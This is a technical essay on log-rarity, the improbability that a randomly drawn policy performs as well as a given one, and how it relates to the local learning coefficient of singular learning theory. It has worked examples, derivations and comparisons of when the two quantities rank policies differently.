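# The local learning coefficient and the log-rarity of strong policies

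## Log-rarity, the improbability of a random policy this good

Log-rarity and the local learning coefficient (LLC) both concern the share of parameter space where performance is good enough. Log-rarity measures the size of that share at one standard of performance. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random does at least as well as a given one. The LLC is the exponent with which the volume of near-optimal parameters around a chosen optimum shrinks as the tolerated loss falls. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Since the two quantities are so closely related, it is natural to ask when one can replace the other.

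### Policies, regret and tolerance

An agent acts in an environment, which responds with observations and a numerical reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of several actions, in every situation. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from one run. Because chance may enter through the environment or the policy, the usual measure of performance is the *expected return*, the average over many runs. A list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, typically determines the policy. We write w for these parameters, d for their count, and J(w) for the expected return of the resulting policy.

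Let J* be the highest expected return that any choice of parameters attains. The *regret* of a policy is J* − J(w), which is zero for the best policies and positive for the rest. Regret plays the same role here as loss does in supervised learning. One can set a performance standard as a *threshold* on the return or as a *tolerance* ε on the regret. If J* is 100 points, a threshold of 90 is equivalent to a tolerance of 10.

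"Random" has no meaning until someone names a *prior*, the probability distribution from which parameters or policies come before any training or selection. For a neural network this might be the distribution that engineers use to initialise the weights. With a prior in hand, the *low-loss volume* is

V(ε) = Pr[ J* − J(w) ≤ ε ], with w drawn from the prior,

and log-rarity is

R(ε) = −log V(ε).

The log-rarity of a single policy is R evaluated at that policy's own regret. It is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats. Each extra bit halves the share of the prior that does at least as well as the policy. By construction, a policy drawn from the prior has a log-rarity of k bits or more with probability at most 2^−k.

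For example, suppose an agent visits each of 20 states once and has four actions in each state. One action earns a point and the other three earn nothing. A deterministic policy picks one action per state, so there are 4^20 policies, and the prior gives each the same probability. Only one is perfect, so a random draw hits it with probability 4^−20 = 2^−40, or about once in 10^12 draws. Its log-rarity is therefore 40 bits (27.7 nats). The other rows of the table follow by counting, since C(20, j) × 3^j policies make exactly j mistakes.

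| Right actions (at least) | Tolerance ε | V(ε) | R(ε), bits | Average draws per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.014 | 6.2 | 72 |
| 15 | 5 | 3.8 × 10^−6 | 18.0 | 262,000 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.6 × 10^−9 | 29.2 | 6.2 × 10^8 |
| 19 | 1 | 5.5 × 10^−11 | 34.1 | 1.8 × 10^10 |
| 20 | 0 | 9.1 × 10^−13 | 40.0 | 1.1 × 10^12 |

Correcting the last mistake adds nearly six bits, more than going from five right actions to ten. Log-rarity cannot exceed 40 bits here because the set of policies is finite. With continuous parameters, the exactly optimal parameters usually have zero prior probability, so R(ε) grows without limit as ε goes to zero, at a rate determined by the exponent of V(ε).

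### From outcomes to policies

The idea began as a measure on outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) quantified how strongly an agent, or any other optimisation process, steers the world towards what it prefers. Given a preference ordering, the score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. Where outcomes form a continuum, a probability measure replaces the count. Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprising so good an outcome would have been with no optimisation process at work.

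A measure on outcomes counts luck in full. The winner of a one-in-a-million lottery scores about 20 bits, even with a policy that loses money on average. Yudkowsky also sketches a variant that avoids this by measuring how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. This requires knowing the plan's probable consequences and having a utility function, not just an ordering of outcomes. Log-rarity is this variant, with policies in place of plans and return in place of utility.

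Sampling policies instead of outcomes requires a reward function, because an ordering of outcomes is not always enough to compare two policies. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines five outcomes, A to E, ranked from worst to best, and a choice between two gambles: 30% B with 70% D, or 40% A with 60% E. The choice depends on how much better E is than D, which the reward function specifies and the ordering does not. Sampling policies also changes the baseline from what the world might have been to what the agent might have done. Another commenter imagines two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. A measure over outcomes gives the two presses vastly different scores, although they are equally easy. If the prior over policies assigns each button a probability of one half, pressing the better one scores exactly one bit.

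Hubinger (2020), in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, wrote Yudkowsky's measure as an integral over actions and then proposed a different measure for whole models. It uses a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution. A model's optimisation power is −log2 q for the q at which the quantilizer performs as well as the model. (Hubinger asks for the smallest q at which the quantilizer is at least as good, but a quantilizer improves as q falls, so q should be the largest such value.) Suppose the returns of random policies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a policy earns 0.9. One policy in ten does at least as well, so the policy's log-rarity is 3.3 bits. The best fifth of policies average 0.9, so the quantilizer version gives 2.3 bits. Log-rarity depends only on the order of the returns, while the quantilizer version also depends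 on how far apart they are.

The closest precedent for log-rarity is a definition by Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, interviewed her. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define the "physicalist intelligence" of an agent as

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr over π∼ξ of [ L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ) ].

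Here G is the agent's program, ⌜G⌝ is its source code, and G* is the policy it carries out. π is a random policy drawn from a baseline distribution ξ. ζ is a prior over hypotheses about the world, L is a loss function, and L_pol is a policy's expected loss under those hypotheses. The formula takes the logarithm of the probability that a random policy has an expected loss no higher than the agent's.

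Log-rarity doesn't need the parts of the surrounding theory that deal with agents that belong to the physical world they reason about. If the environment is fixed, ξ is the prior over policies, and regret replaces L_pol, then the event inside the brackets becomes "the random policy's regret is at most the agent's", and g becomes R at the agent's regret. Kosoy and Appel remark that no agent in their framework can reach infinite g, but they expect arbitrarily high finite values in an infinite version of the theory, because a program could search by brute force for a policy whose loss is within any chosen ε of the best.

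### Only the ranking counts

Log-rarity depends only on the prior and on how the policies rank by expected return. Squaring every expected return in the 20-state problem stretches the ε-axis but leaves each policy's rank, and so its number of bits, unchanged. Squaring the returns before averaging them, however, could change the ranking. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives the example of two investors, one maximising money and the other its logarithm, who agree about every certain result but disagree about gambles.

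Log-rarity doesn't measure how much better one option is than another. The second-best of three options scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *How to measure optimisation power* argues that a solution may be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and that an AI that finds it is nothing to fear. A reply in the comments attributes this problem to the task. If half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That seems right, and it is a reason to report a policy's log-rarity together with its return.

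It is hard to define a measure that also accounts for the size of the utilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a formula that measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst possible outcome. The formula then takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding a hypothetical catastrophe with probability zero pushes this score towards zero. Log-rarity avoids this problem because an event with probability zero adds nothing to V(ε).

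Log-rarity also doesn't measure how hard a policy is to find by intelligent search. Finding a number y with x + y = z is trivial, while finding truth values that satisfy an arbitrary logical formula has no known efficient method, yet a random guess can be equally likely to succeed at both. In the 20-state problem, a learner that sees its points after every action can try the actions in each state one by one and find the 40-bit policy in at most 80 trials. Yudkowsky accepted this distinction in reply to a commenter, saying that the aim was to integrate over a measure, not to describe the space in terms of one particular search method.

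### The choice of prior

The choice of prior can greatly change a policy's log-rarity. Suppose the right action in all 20 states is "left". Under the uniform prior, the perfect policy has a log-rarity of 40 bits. Now consider a prior that half the time picks one action at random and repeats it in every state, and otherwise draws uniformly. "Always left" then has a probability just over one eighth, so its log-rarity drops to about 3 bits, although the policy and the environment are the same. One critic in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* holds that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem", because it already contains the judgement of which tasks are hard. Another objects that a well-informed observer would be surprised by nothing and so would see no optimisation anywhere.

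The Bayesian reply in the same discussion is that the measure is deliberately relative to a hypothesis. It measures how surprising the result would be to someone who assumed that no optimiser was present, and someone who knows there is one can still compute it. This is enough for log-rarity if whoever quotes R also states the prior, because R is then a mathematical fact about a policy, an environment and a distribution. R is weaker as evidence that an optimiser exists. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares the measure to a p-value. If every optimiser were known to reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would count against optimisation, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

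Other replies try to single out one prior. Hubinger proposes a universal prior, which gives simple policies more weight than complex ones, and Kosoy and Appel also suggest simplicity priors. Comments on *PreDCA*, an account of Kosoy's proposal for inferring an agent's goals from its program, describe a problem with using a uniform prior there. The proposal weights a candidate utility function U by 2^−K(U), where K(U) is the length of its shortest program, divided by the probability that a random policy does at least as well by U. If U rewards exact imitation of the agent, then by the commenter's count each further action that U specifies adds one bit to the program, which halves the numerator, while the denominator is divided by N, the number of equally likely actions. With four possible actions, the weight doubles for each action specified, so the utility function with the most weight is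 a transcript of the agent's behaviour.

A simplicity prior removes the incentive. A policy whose shortest program has ℓ bits receives a probability of about 2^−ℓ, so its log-rarity cannot exceed about ℓ bits under any utility function. But one commenter on *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* points out that a short program can point to a policy trillions of pages long if somebody in a very simple universe writes it down in a prominent place. Shortest program lengths are also uncomputable, which rules out exact sampling.

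For a neural policy, the initialisation distribution is the practical choice of prior, since training starts from it and anyone can sample from it. The effect of this choice can be bounded. If one prior's density is never more than K times another's, its low-loss volume is also at most K times the other's, so the log-rarity R under the second prior exceeds that under the first by at most log K. This difference is negligible when K is small and R is large, but K can be large in high dimensions. With d parameters, the density of a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 reaches 2^d times that of one with standard deviation 2, so the bound allows a difference of d bits, or a million bits for a network with a million parameters.

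### Why plain sampling fails

The definition suggests an obvious estimate, known as plain Monte Carlo. Draw N policies from the prior, evaluate each one, and divide the number of successes by N. The result is correct on average and has standard deviation √(V(1 − V)/N). Dividing by V gives the relative error,

√((1 − V)/(N V)) ≈ 1/√(N V) when V is small.

The expected number of successes is N V, and a relative error of 10% requires about a hundred successes. With a threshold of 15 right actions out of 20, this takes 26 million draws, or under half a minute at a million evaluations per second. For the perfect policy, it takes 1.1 × 10^14 draws, or about three and a half years at the same speed.

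Because R is logarithmic in V, estimating it does not require a very precise estimate of V. A 10% error in V shifts R by only 0.14 bits, and two successes are enough to estimate R with an error of roughly one bit. But two successes still take about 2 × 10^12 draws. With a million draws, the chance of finding the perfect policy even once is below one in a million, so the estimate of V will almost certainly be zero and the estimate of R infinite. If none of N draws succeeds, the experiment supports only the bound that V is below about 3/N, at 95% confidence. For a million draws, this puts R above 18.3 bits, while the true value is 40.

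Each additional bit of log-rarity doubles the expected number of random draws needed to find a policy this good, so a 300-bit policy would take about 10^90 draws. A counting formula gives the log-rarity in the 20-state problem, but no such formula is available for a neural policy, so practical estimates have to reach the rare region in stages. Multilevel splitting does this by setting a series of rising thresholds, estimating the probability of reaching each one given that the previous one was reached, and multiplying these larger probabilities together.

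## The local learning coefficient, the rate at which low-loss volume shrinks

Random draws almost never land in the region a strong policy occupies, but singular learning theory gives a formula for how that region's volume changes with the tolerance.

### The volume law

Let w* be a local minimum of the loss, which for a policy is the regret. Draw a closed ball around w* small enough that no point inside it has a lower loss than w*. Let V_B(ε) be the prior probability of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by at most ε. Then, as ε goes to zero,

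V_B(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the proof for the whole parameter space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the law to a ball and gave the exponent its name.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) at w*, called the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry. It is a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is an integer between 1 and d, and when m = 1 the logarithmic factor disappears. The volume constant c is positive and depends on the prior density and on how steeply the loss rises around w*. The LLC does not include c, although c can determine which of two policies is rarer at a given tolerance.

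When m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^−λ, which adds λ bits to −log2 V_B(ε). Lau and colleagues therefore describe the LLC as the number of additional bits needed to halve an error that is already small. The error must already be small because the power law is accurate only at small tolerances.

### Why a quadratic loss gives d/2

Suppose the loss is quadratic around w* and curves upwards in every direction. After a rotation of the axes, the excess loss is a1 w1² + … + ad wd², with every a positive and w measured from w*. The points with excess loss at most ε fill an ellipsoid whose half-width along axis i is √(ε/ai). If ρ is the prior density at w* and v_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions, then

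V_B(ε) ≈ ρ v_d ε^(d/2) / √(a1 a2 ⋯ ad).

So λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the curvatures enter only through c. Halving ε narrows the ellipsoid by a factor of √2 along each axis, which reduces the log-volume by half a bit per parameter. A quadratic minimum in a million parameters therefore has an LLC of 500,000, however sharp or gentle it is.

Degenerate directions add less to λ than quadratic ones. If the loss doesn't change at all along some axis, the low-loss region keeps its full width there and the axis adds nothing to λ. If the loss grows as w⁴, the half-width is proportional to ε^(1/4) and the axis adds a quarter. The LLC can't exceed d/2 at a minimum in the interior of the parameter space where the prior is positive. This is because a smooth loss rises no faster than some multiple of the squared distance from its minimum, so the low-loss region contains a ball with a radius proportional to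 √ε. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, states that λ over the whole space is strictly below d/2 if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has determinant zero at some optimum with positive prior density.

Neural networks have such directions because different weights can compute the same function. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive the LLC for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so each unit adds one free direction. A network with 10 inputs, 8 hidden units and 5 outputs has 120 weights and 8 free directions. At a generic exact solution, their formula gives λ = (120 −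 8)/2 = 56, compared with 60 for a quadratic minimum. They call 2λ the local effective dimension, which here is 112, the number of weights minus the number of free directions.

The rank of the Hessian, which counts the directions in which the loss curves, does not always equal 2λ. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to the theory, gives the counterexample of a loss whose second derivatives all vanish at the minimum. The rank is zero there, even though the loss still varies with the parameters.

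### Two losses on a square

Lau and colleagues illustrate the exponent with two losses, w1² + w2² and w1²w2⁴. Both are zero at the origin. Let the prior be uniform on the square [−1, 1]², which has area 4.

The points with w1² + w2² ≤ ε form a disc of area πε, as long as ε is at most 1. Dividing by 4 gives

V(ε) = πε/4,

so λ = 1, m = 1 and c = π/4.

For the other loss, the condition w1²w2⁴ ≤ ε is equivalent to |w1| ≤ √ε/w2². If |w2| is at most ε^(1/4), the right-hand side is at least 1 and every w1 in the square qualifies. This strip contributes ε^(1/4) to the volume. For larger |w2|, a fraction √ε/w2² of the values of w1 qualifies, and integrating this fraction over |w2| from ε^(1/4) to 1 gives ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2). Altogether,

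V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2).

The term with the smaller exponent dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4, m = 1 and c = 2.

| Tolerance ε | w1² + w2²: V(ε) | bits | w1²w2⁴: V(ε) | bits | bits added by halving ε, second loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 7.9 × 10^−3 | 7.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 10^−4 | 7.9 × 10^−5 | 13.6 | 0.19 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 10^−8 | 7.9 × 10^−9 | 26.9 | 0.020 | 5.7 | 0.249 |

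At ε = 10^−4, a random point in the square meets the tolerance about once in 12,700 draws for the first loss and about once in five for the second. Halving the tolerance makes such points exactly one bit rarer for the first loss. For the second, it makes them less than a quarter of a bit rarer, and the change approaches a quarter of a bit as ε shrinks and the term −ε^(1/2) becomes negligible.

Watanabe also writes the exponent as the limit of log V(ε)/log ε. This is correct, but the ratio converges slowly because the contribution of log c shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/ε). For the second loss at ε = 10^−8, the ratio gives 0.213. Comparing the volumes before and after halving the tolerance gives 0.249, which is more accurate because c cancels.

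### Finding λ and m in general

Most losses do not allow a direct calculation of the volume. Watanabe instead uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = average over the prior of K(w)^z,

where K(w) is the excess loss. A term c ε^λ in the volume produces a term cλ/(z + λ) in ζ(z), which becomes infinite at z = −λ. The largest value of z at which ζ has such a pole is therefore −λ, and m is the order of the pole.

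The second loss on the square is a product of a function of w1 and a function of w2, so the average splits into two factors:

ζ(z) = 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)).

The poles are at −1/2 and −1/4. The larger, −1/4, is simple, which confirms λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Changing the loss to w1²w2² gives 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The volume is then √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). Because of the logarithm, halving ε shrinks the volume by fewer than λ bits. The reduction is 0.41 bits at ε = 10^−4 and 0.47 at 10^−12, so when m is above 1, λ can differ noticeably from the number of bits per halving at any tolerance that one could test.

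When the loss is not already a product of powers, a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees a change of coordinates that turns it into one, piece by piece. In each piece, the loss becomes u1^(2k1) ⋯ ud^(2kd), and the prior density times the volume factor of the coordinate change becomes |u1^h1 ⋯ ud^hd| times a positive function. Watanabe gives λ as the smallest value of (hj + 1)/(2kj) over all coordinates and pieces. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that attain this value in any one piece.

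The loss w1² + w2² is an example. The substitution w1 = u1, w2 = u1u2 covers the part of the square where |w2| ≤ |w1|. The loss becomes u1²(1 + u2²). The factor 1 + u2² is positive and doesn't affect the exponent, so k1 = 1. The area factor is |u1|, so h1 = 1. So λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. The other part of the square gives the same value by symmetry.

For large models, the coordinates needed to calculate the LLC exactly are very hard to find. Exact values are known only for certain model families, so in practice researchers estimate the LLC by sampling parameters near w* and averaging the rise in loss.

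### When the law holds

The usual conditions are that the loss is analytic, the parameter space is compact (closed and bounded), and the prior is smooth and positive at the optimum. The theory was developed for log-likelihood losses, and some of its theorems about learning from data also require a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. The volume law does not require this extra condition. It involves only a non-negative function and a prior, so regret can replace the loss.

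A function is analytic if a convergent power series describes it around every point. Without this condition, the loss could be flatter near its minimum than any power of w. For example, exp(−1/w²), set to zero at w = 0, is smooth but not analytic at that point. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1], its V(ε) is 1/√(log 1/ε), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. Expected return is analytic in many simple cases. If an environment has finitely many states, actions and steps, J(w) is a finite sum of rewards multiplied by products of probabilities, so it is analytic whenever the action probabilities are. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, have kinks, so the standard theorem does not cover them. Watanabe notes that the theorem still holds when an analytic loss is multiplied by a positive function, even if the product is no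 longer analytic.

Compactness of the parameter space matters for a very common kind of policy. With one state and two actions, suppose the policy picks the right action with probability 1/(1 + e^−w). The regret is 1/(1 + e^w), which approaches zero only as w goes to infinity. Under a standard Gaussian prior, halving the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the log-rarity by 5.2 bits, and halving it from 10^−4 raises it by 9.7. The increase per halving keeps growing as the tolerance shrinks, so no finite λ exists. Confining w to [−5, 5] restores the power law but puts the optimum on the boundary, where regret rises linearly rather than quadratically. With a uniform prior the exponent is then 1, above the upper limit of d/2 = 1/2 for an optimum in the interior.

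*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) states that λ and m don't depend on the prior as long as it is non-zero at the point in question. A prior that is zero there can raise λ. For the loss w² on [−1, 1], a uniform prior gives V(ε) = √ε, but the prior density |w| gives V(ε) = ε, which doubles λ from 1/2 to 1. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Watanabe points out that it is zero at singularities, so λ is at least d/2 even in singular models.

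### Local and global coefficients

Log-rarity includes every parameter setting that is good enough, so it corresponds to the volume over the whole space. This volume follows the same law with its own exponent, the *global* learning coefficient. The smallest local coefficient among the global minima determines the global coefficient.

The set of global minima is compact, so finitely many small balls cover it. Outside those balls, the loss exceeds its minimum by at least some positive amount δ. Once ε is below δ, every point whose loss is within ε of the minimum lies in one of the balls. V(ε) is therefore at least the largest of their low-loss volumes and at most the sum of all of them. Each volume scales with its own power of ε, and the term with the smallest exponent dominates a finite sum as ε shrinks. If several balls share that exponent, the largest multiplicity determines the dominant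 term.

Take the loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ with a uniform prior on [−2, 2]. It has two global minima. Near −1 it behaves like 16(w + 1)², so λ = 1/2. Near 1 it behaves like 4(w − 1)⁴, so λ = 1/4. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ 0.125 ε^(1/2) + 0.354 ε^(1/4).

The minimum at −1 accounts for 3.4% of the low-loss volume at ε = 10^−4 and 0.35% at ε = 10^−8. The global coefficient is 1/4, even though a policy at −1 is equally good and has a local coefficient of 1/2.

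*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) observes that the LLC at any single optimum is an upper bound on the global coefficient, and that finding the exact value requires checking all the optima. Training usually ends at one point, so a measured LLC is at best an upper bound, and only if the trained policy is globally optimal.

The choice of ball also affects the exponent. With the loss w1²w2⁴, every point on either axis is a global minimum. Near w* = (0, 0.5), the loss is close to a multiple of w1², so a small ball gives λ = 1/2. A ball with a radius above 0.5 includes the origin, and λ drops to 1/4. To connect the LLC with Bayesian learning, Lau and colleagues assume that w* is at least as degenerate as any point in its ball with the same loss, which rules out the larger ball here.

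A local minimum that falls short of the best return also has an LLC, but it can't affect the global exponent, because the points around it stop counting towards the volume once ε is smaller than its shortfall. At larger tolerances it may still supply most of the volume. Watanabe derives a similar trade-off between loss and LLC for Bayesian learning from n observations. Up to smaller terms, the region around minimum k has a free energy (the negative logarithm of its total posterior weight before normalisation) of n L_k + λ_k log n, where L_k is its loss and λ_k its LLC. The region with the lowest free energy dominates. Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.01 higher than another, but an LLC of 2 instead of 5. By this formula, it dominates until n reaches about 2,300, and the minimum with the lower loss dominates after that.

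### Changing the parameters

The same family of policies can be parameterised in many ways. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables that has a smooth inverse and preserves every policy's loss. Near w*, such a map scales volume by a factor between two positive constants c1 and c2, so the new low-loss volume is between c1 and c2 times the old one at every ε. The map can therefore change the volume constant but not the exponent or the multiplicity.

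Unlike the LLC, the volume at a fixed tolerance depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose we replace w2 by u2 = 10w2 in the loss w1² + w2² and put a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]² in the new coordinates. The disc becomes an ellipse with ten times the area, so at ε = 10^−4 the log-rarity falls from 13.6 bits to 10.3. The LLC is 1 in both cases. Measures of flatness based on the Hessian also change under this kind of rescaling, which is a common objection to them. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the curvatures but not the network's outputs.

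The drop of 3.3 bits comes from choosing a new prior, not from changing coordinates. Carrying the old prior over to the new coordinates, so that each set of policies keeps its probability, leaves V(ε) and log-rarity unchanged. The volume factor of the map then becomes part of the new prior density, as *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) remarks for thresholds at interior points. The LLC stays the same even under a newly chosen prior, as long as that prior is smooth and positive at the optimum.

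The inverse must be smooth for the LLC to stay the same. Setting w = u³ turns the loss w² into u⁶, and with a uniform prior on u the exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. Lau and colleagues use a similar effect to show that the LLC describes how a particular model implements a function, not how complex the function is. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f1(x) + (1 − w⁸)f2(x), where f1 is a simple function such as the identity and f2 is a random lookup table. If f1 is the target, the optimum is w = 1 and the LLC is 1/2. If f2 is the target, the optimum is w = 0, where the squared error grows as w¹⁶, and the LLC is 1/16. The lookup table has the lower LLC only because w enters the model as w⁸, which is very flat near 0.

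## How the two quantities are related, and when they rank policies differently

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides of the volume law gives an equation for log-rarity:

R(ε) = λ log(1/ε) − (m − 1) log log(1/ε) − log c + o(1),

where o(1) is a remainder that vanishes as ε goes to zero. R covers the whole parameter space, so λ, m and c are the global values here. Inside a ball around one minimum, the same equation holds for −log V_B(ε), and λ is then the LLC.

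### Height and slope

Suppose we plot R against log(1/ε). A policy's log-rarity is the height of this curve at the policy's own regret, and the learning coefficient λ is the slope that the curve approaches as the tolerance ε shrinks. When m = 1, the curve approaches a straight line with slope λ and intercept −log c. When m is above 1, the slope is about λ − (m − 1)/log(1/ε), which approaches λ from below.

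Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, draw the same distinction between their measure and the LLC. They want the volume itself rather than its logarithmic derivative, and at every cutoff rather than only in the limit. They also want to compare largely unrelated neighbourhoods, such as those of a network that generalises well and one that generalises badly.

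Theoretical work often drops the constant because the theory concerns a limit. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives the equation above for a code in which a sender first describes a model and then sends n data points encoded with it. The description takes −log V(ε) nats, and the best tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. As n grows, λ log n eventually exceeds any fixed constant, so the paper leaves −log c inside a bounded error term. But the rarity of a 90-point policy depends on V(ε) at one fixed tolerance, where −log c may be the largest term in the equation.

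For example, let the regret near the optimum be the sum of the squares of d parameters, and let the prior be a standard Gaussian centred there. Then λ = d/2, and Stirling's formula gives

R(ε) ≈ (d/2) [log(1/ε) + log d − 1].

With a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the term with the LLC contributes 2.3 million nats and the constant contributes 6.4 million.

### What it takes to replace log-rarity

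Log-rarity ranks policies by expected return within one family of policies and under one prior. Two policies with the same return have the same log-rarity, but their LLCs can differ, as they did for the two global minima of (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴. Every policy has a log-rarity, but the LLC isn't defined at a policy that small parameter changes could improve. At a local minimum with a regret of 10 points, the LLC describes how the nearby volume grows as the allowed regret rises above 10. The policy's log-rarity depends on the total volume with regret at or below 10, most of which may be elsewhere in parameter space.

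Experiments have found that the two quantities sometimes rank policies in the same order, but not always. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended singular learning theory from loss to regret and trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a grid. From one stage of training to the next, the regret fell and the estimated LLC rose, so log-rarity and the LLC ranked the stages in the same order. But during the last stage, the estimated LLC gradually fell in every run while the policy and its regret, and therefore its log-rarity, hardly changed. The drift came from changes in how the weights represented the policy.

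The LLC is a more plausible substitute when the comparison is between two volume curves, such as those of two architectures on one task. If m = 1 for both, the difference in log-rarity at tolerance ε is

R_A − R_B ≈ (λ_A − λ_B) log(1/ε) − log(c_A/c_B).

To conclude from the LLCs alone that A is rarer than B, one has to assume that

- the tolerance lies in the power-law range of both curves;
- the constants are equal, or known, or too close to change the sign;
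- the basin where one measured the LLC holds nearly all the low-loss volume;
- both regrets are on the same scale.

### The tolerance must be small enough

The range in which the power law holds can be very narrow. Consider the regret w⁴ + 0.001w² with a uniform prior on [−1, 1]. The quadratic term dominates very close to zero, so λ = 1/2. But the quartic term is larger once |w| exceeds about 0.03, where the regret is only about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Halving the tolerance ε from 10⁻² adds 0.25 bits to the log-rarity, as it would for a pure quartic. Halving it from 10⁻⁶ adds 0.38 bits, and halving it from 10⁻⁸ adds 0.50.

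Extrapolating with the true λ would then give an impossible probability. At ε = 10^−8 the log-rarity is 8.3 bits. Raising the tolerance to 10^−2 with a slope of 1/2 would subtract 10 bits, leaving −1.7 bits, or a probability of 3.1. The correct log-rarity at 10^−2 is 1.7 bits. The LLC at w = 0 is exactly 1/2, but it describes a range of tolerances that may not matter to anyone.

Local minima with slightly worse returns cause a similar problem, because the volume around them is included until ε falls below their shortfall. Some regrets follow no power law at any tolerance, as with the policy in the previous section whose optimum lay at infinity.

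### Different constants can reverse the ranking

Suppose two architectures, A and B, have low-loss volumes of 10⁻⁶ε and ε³ on the same task. A might have two parameters and a very steep optimum, while B might have six parameters and a gentle one. Their learning coefficients are 1 and 3, so judging by the coefficients alone, good policies would be rarer in B.

| Tolerance ε | A: R(ε), bits | B: R(ε), bits | Rarer |
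|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−1 | 23.3 | 10.0 | A |
| 10^−2 | 26.6 | 19.9 | A |
| 10^−3 | 29.9 | 29.9 | equal |
| 10^−4 | 33.2 | 39.9 | B |
| 10^−5 | 36.5 | 49.8 | B |

The order reverses at ε = 10^−3. At a tolerance of 0.1, good policies are about 10,000 times rarer in A, even though A has the smaller coefficient. In general, the two curves cross at

ε = (c_A/c_B)^(1/(λ_B − λ_A)).

This tolerance is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents. If B's exponent were 1.5 instead of 3, with the same constants, the curves would cross at 10^−12. For any realistic tolerance, the constants would then determine which architecture's good policies are rarer.

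The same omission affects predictions about learning. Elliott and colleagues extend Watanabe's trade-off between loss and LLC to regret, with n now the number of trajectories. Let δG be the extra regret of the simpler region, the one with the lower LLC, and let δλ be the gap between the two LLCs. Without the constants, the simpler region dominates until n δG = δλ log n, or about 2,300 trajectories for the gaps of 0.01 and 3 in the earlier example. Keeping the constants changes the condition to

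n δG = δλ log n + log(c_1/c_2),

with c_1 for the simpler region. If c_1 is a thousand times smaller than c_2, the switch comes at about 1,500 trajectories. If it is a billion times smaller, the posterior never prefers the simpler region at all. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that such terms can matter when n is low, and that a different prior could delay the switch or remove it.

### The width of the prior

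Changing the prior is the easiest way to change the constant. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation s, centred on a quadratic minimum. Halving s leaves the LLC at d/2 but multiplies the volume at small tolerances by 2^d. Log-rarity therefore falls by d log 2, or one bit per parameter, which is the most that the earlier bound for two such priors allows.

Halving s lowers the log-rarity by the full d log 2 only when ε is small. For example, with two parameters, a regret of w1² + w2² and s starting at 1, halving s lowers the log-rarity by 1.99 bits at ε = 0.01 but by only 1.14 bits at ε = 1. At large tolerances, most draws succeed under either prior, so halving s makes little difference.

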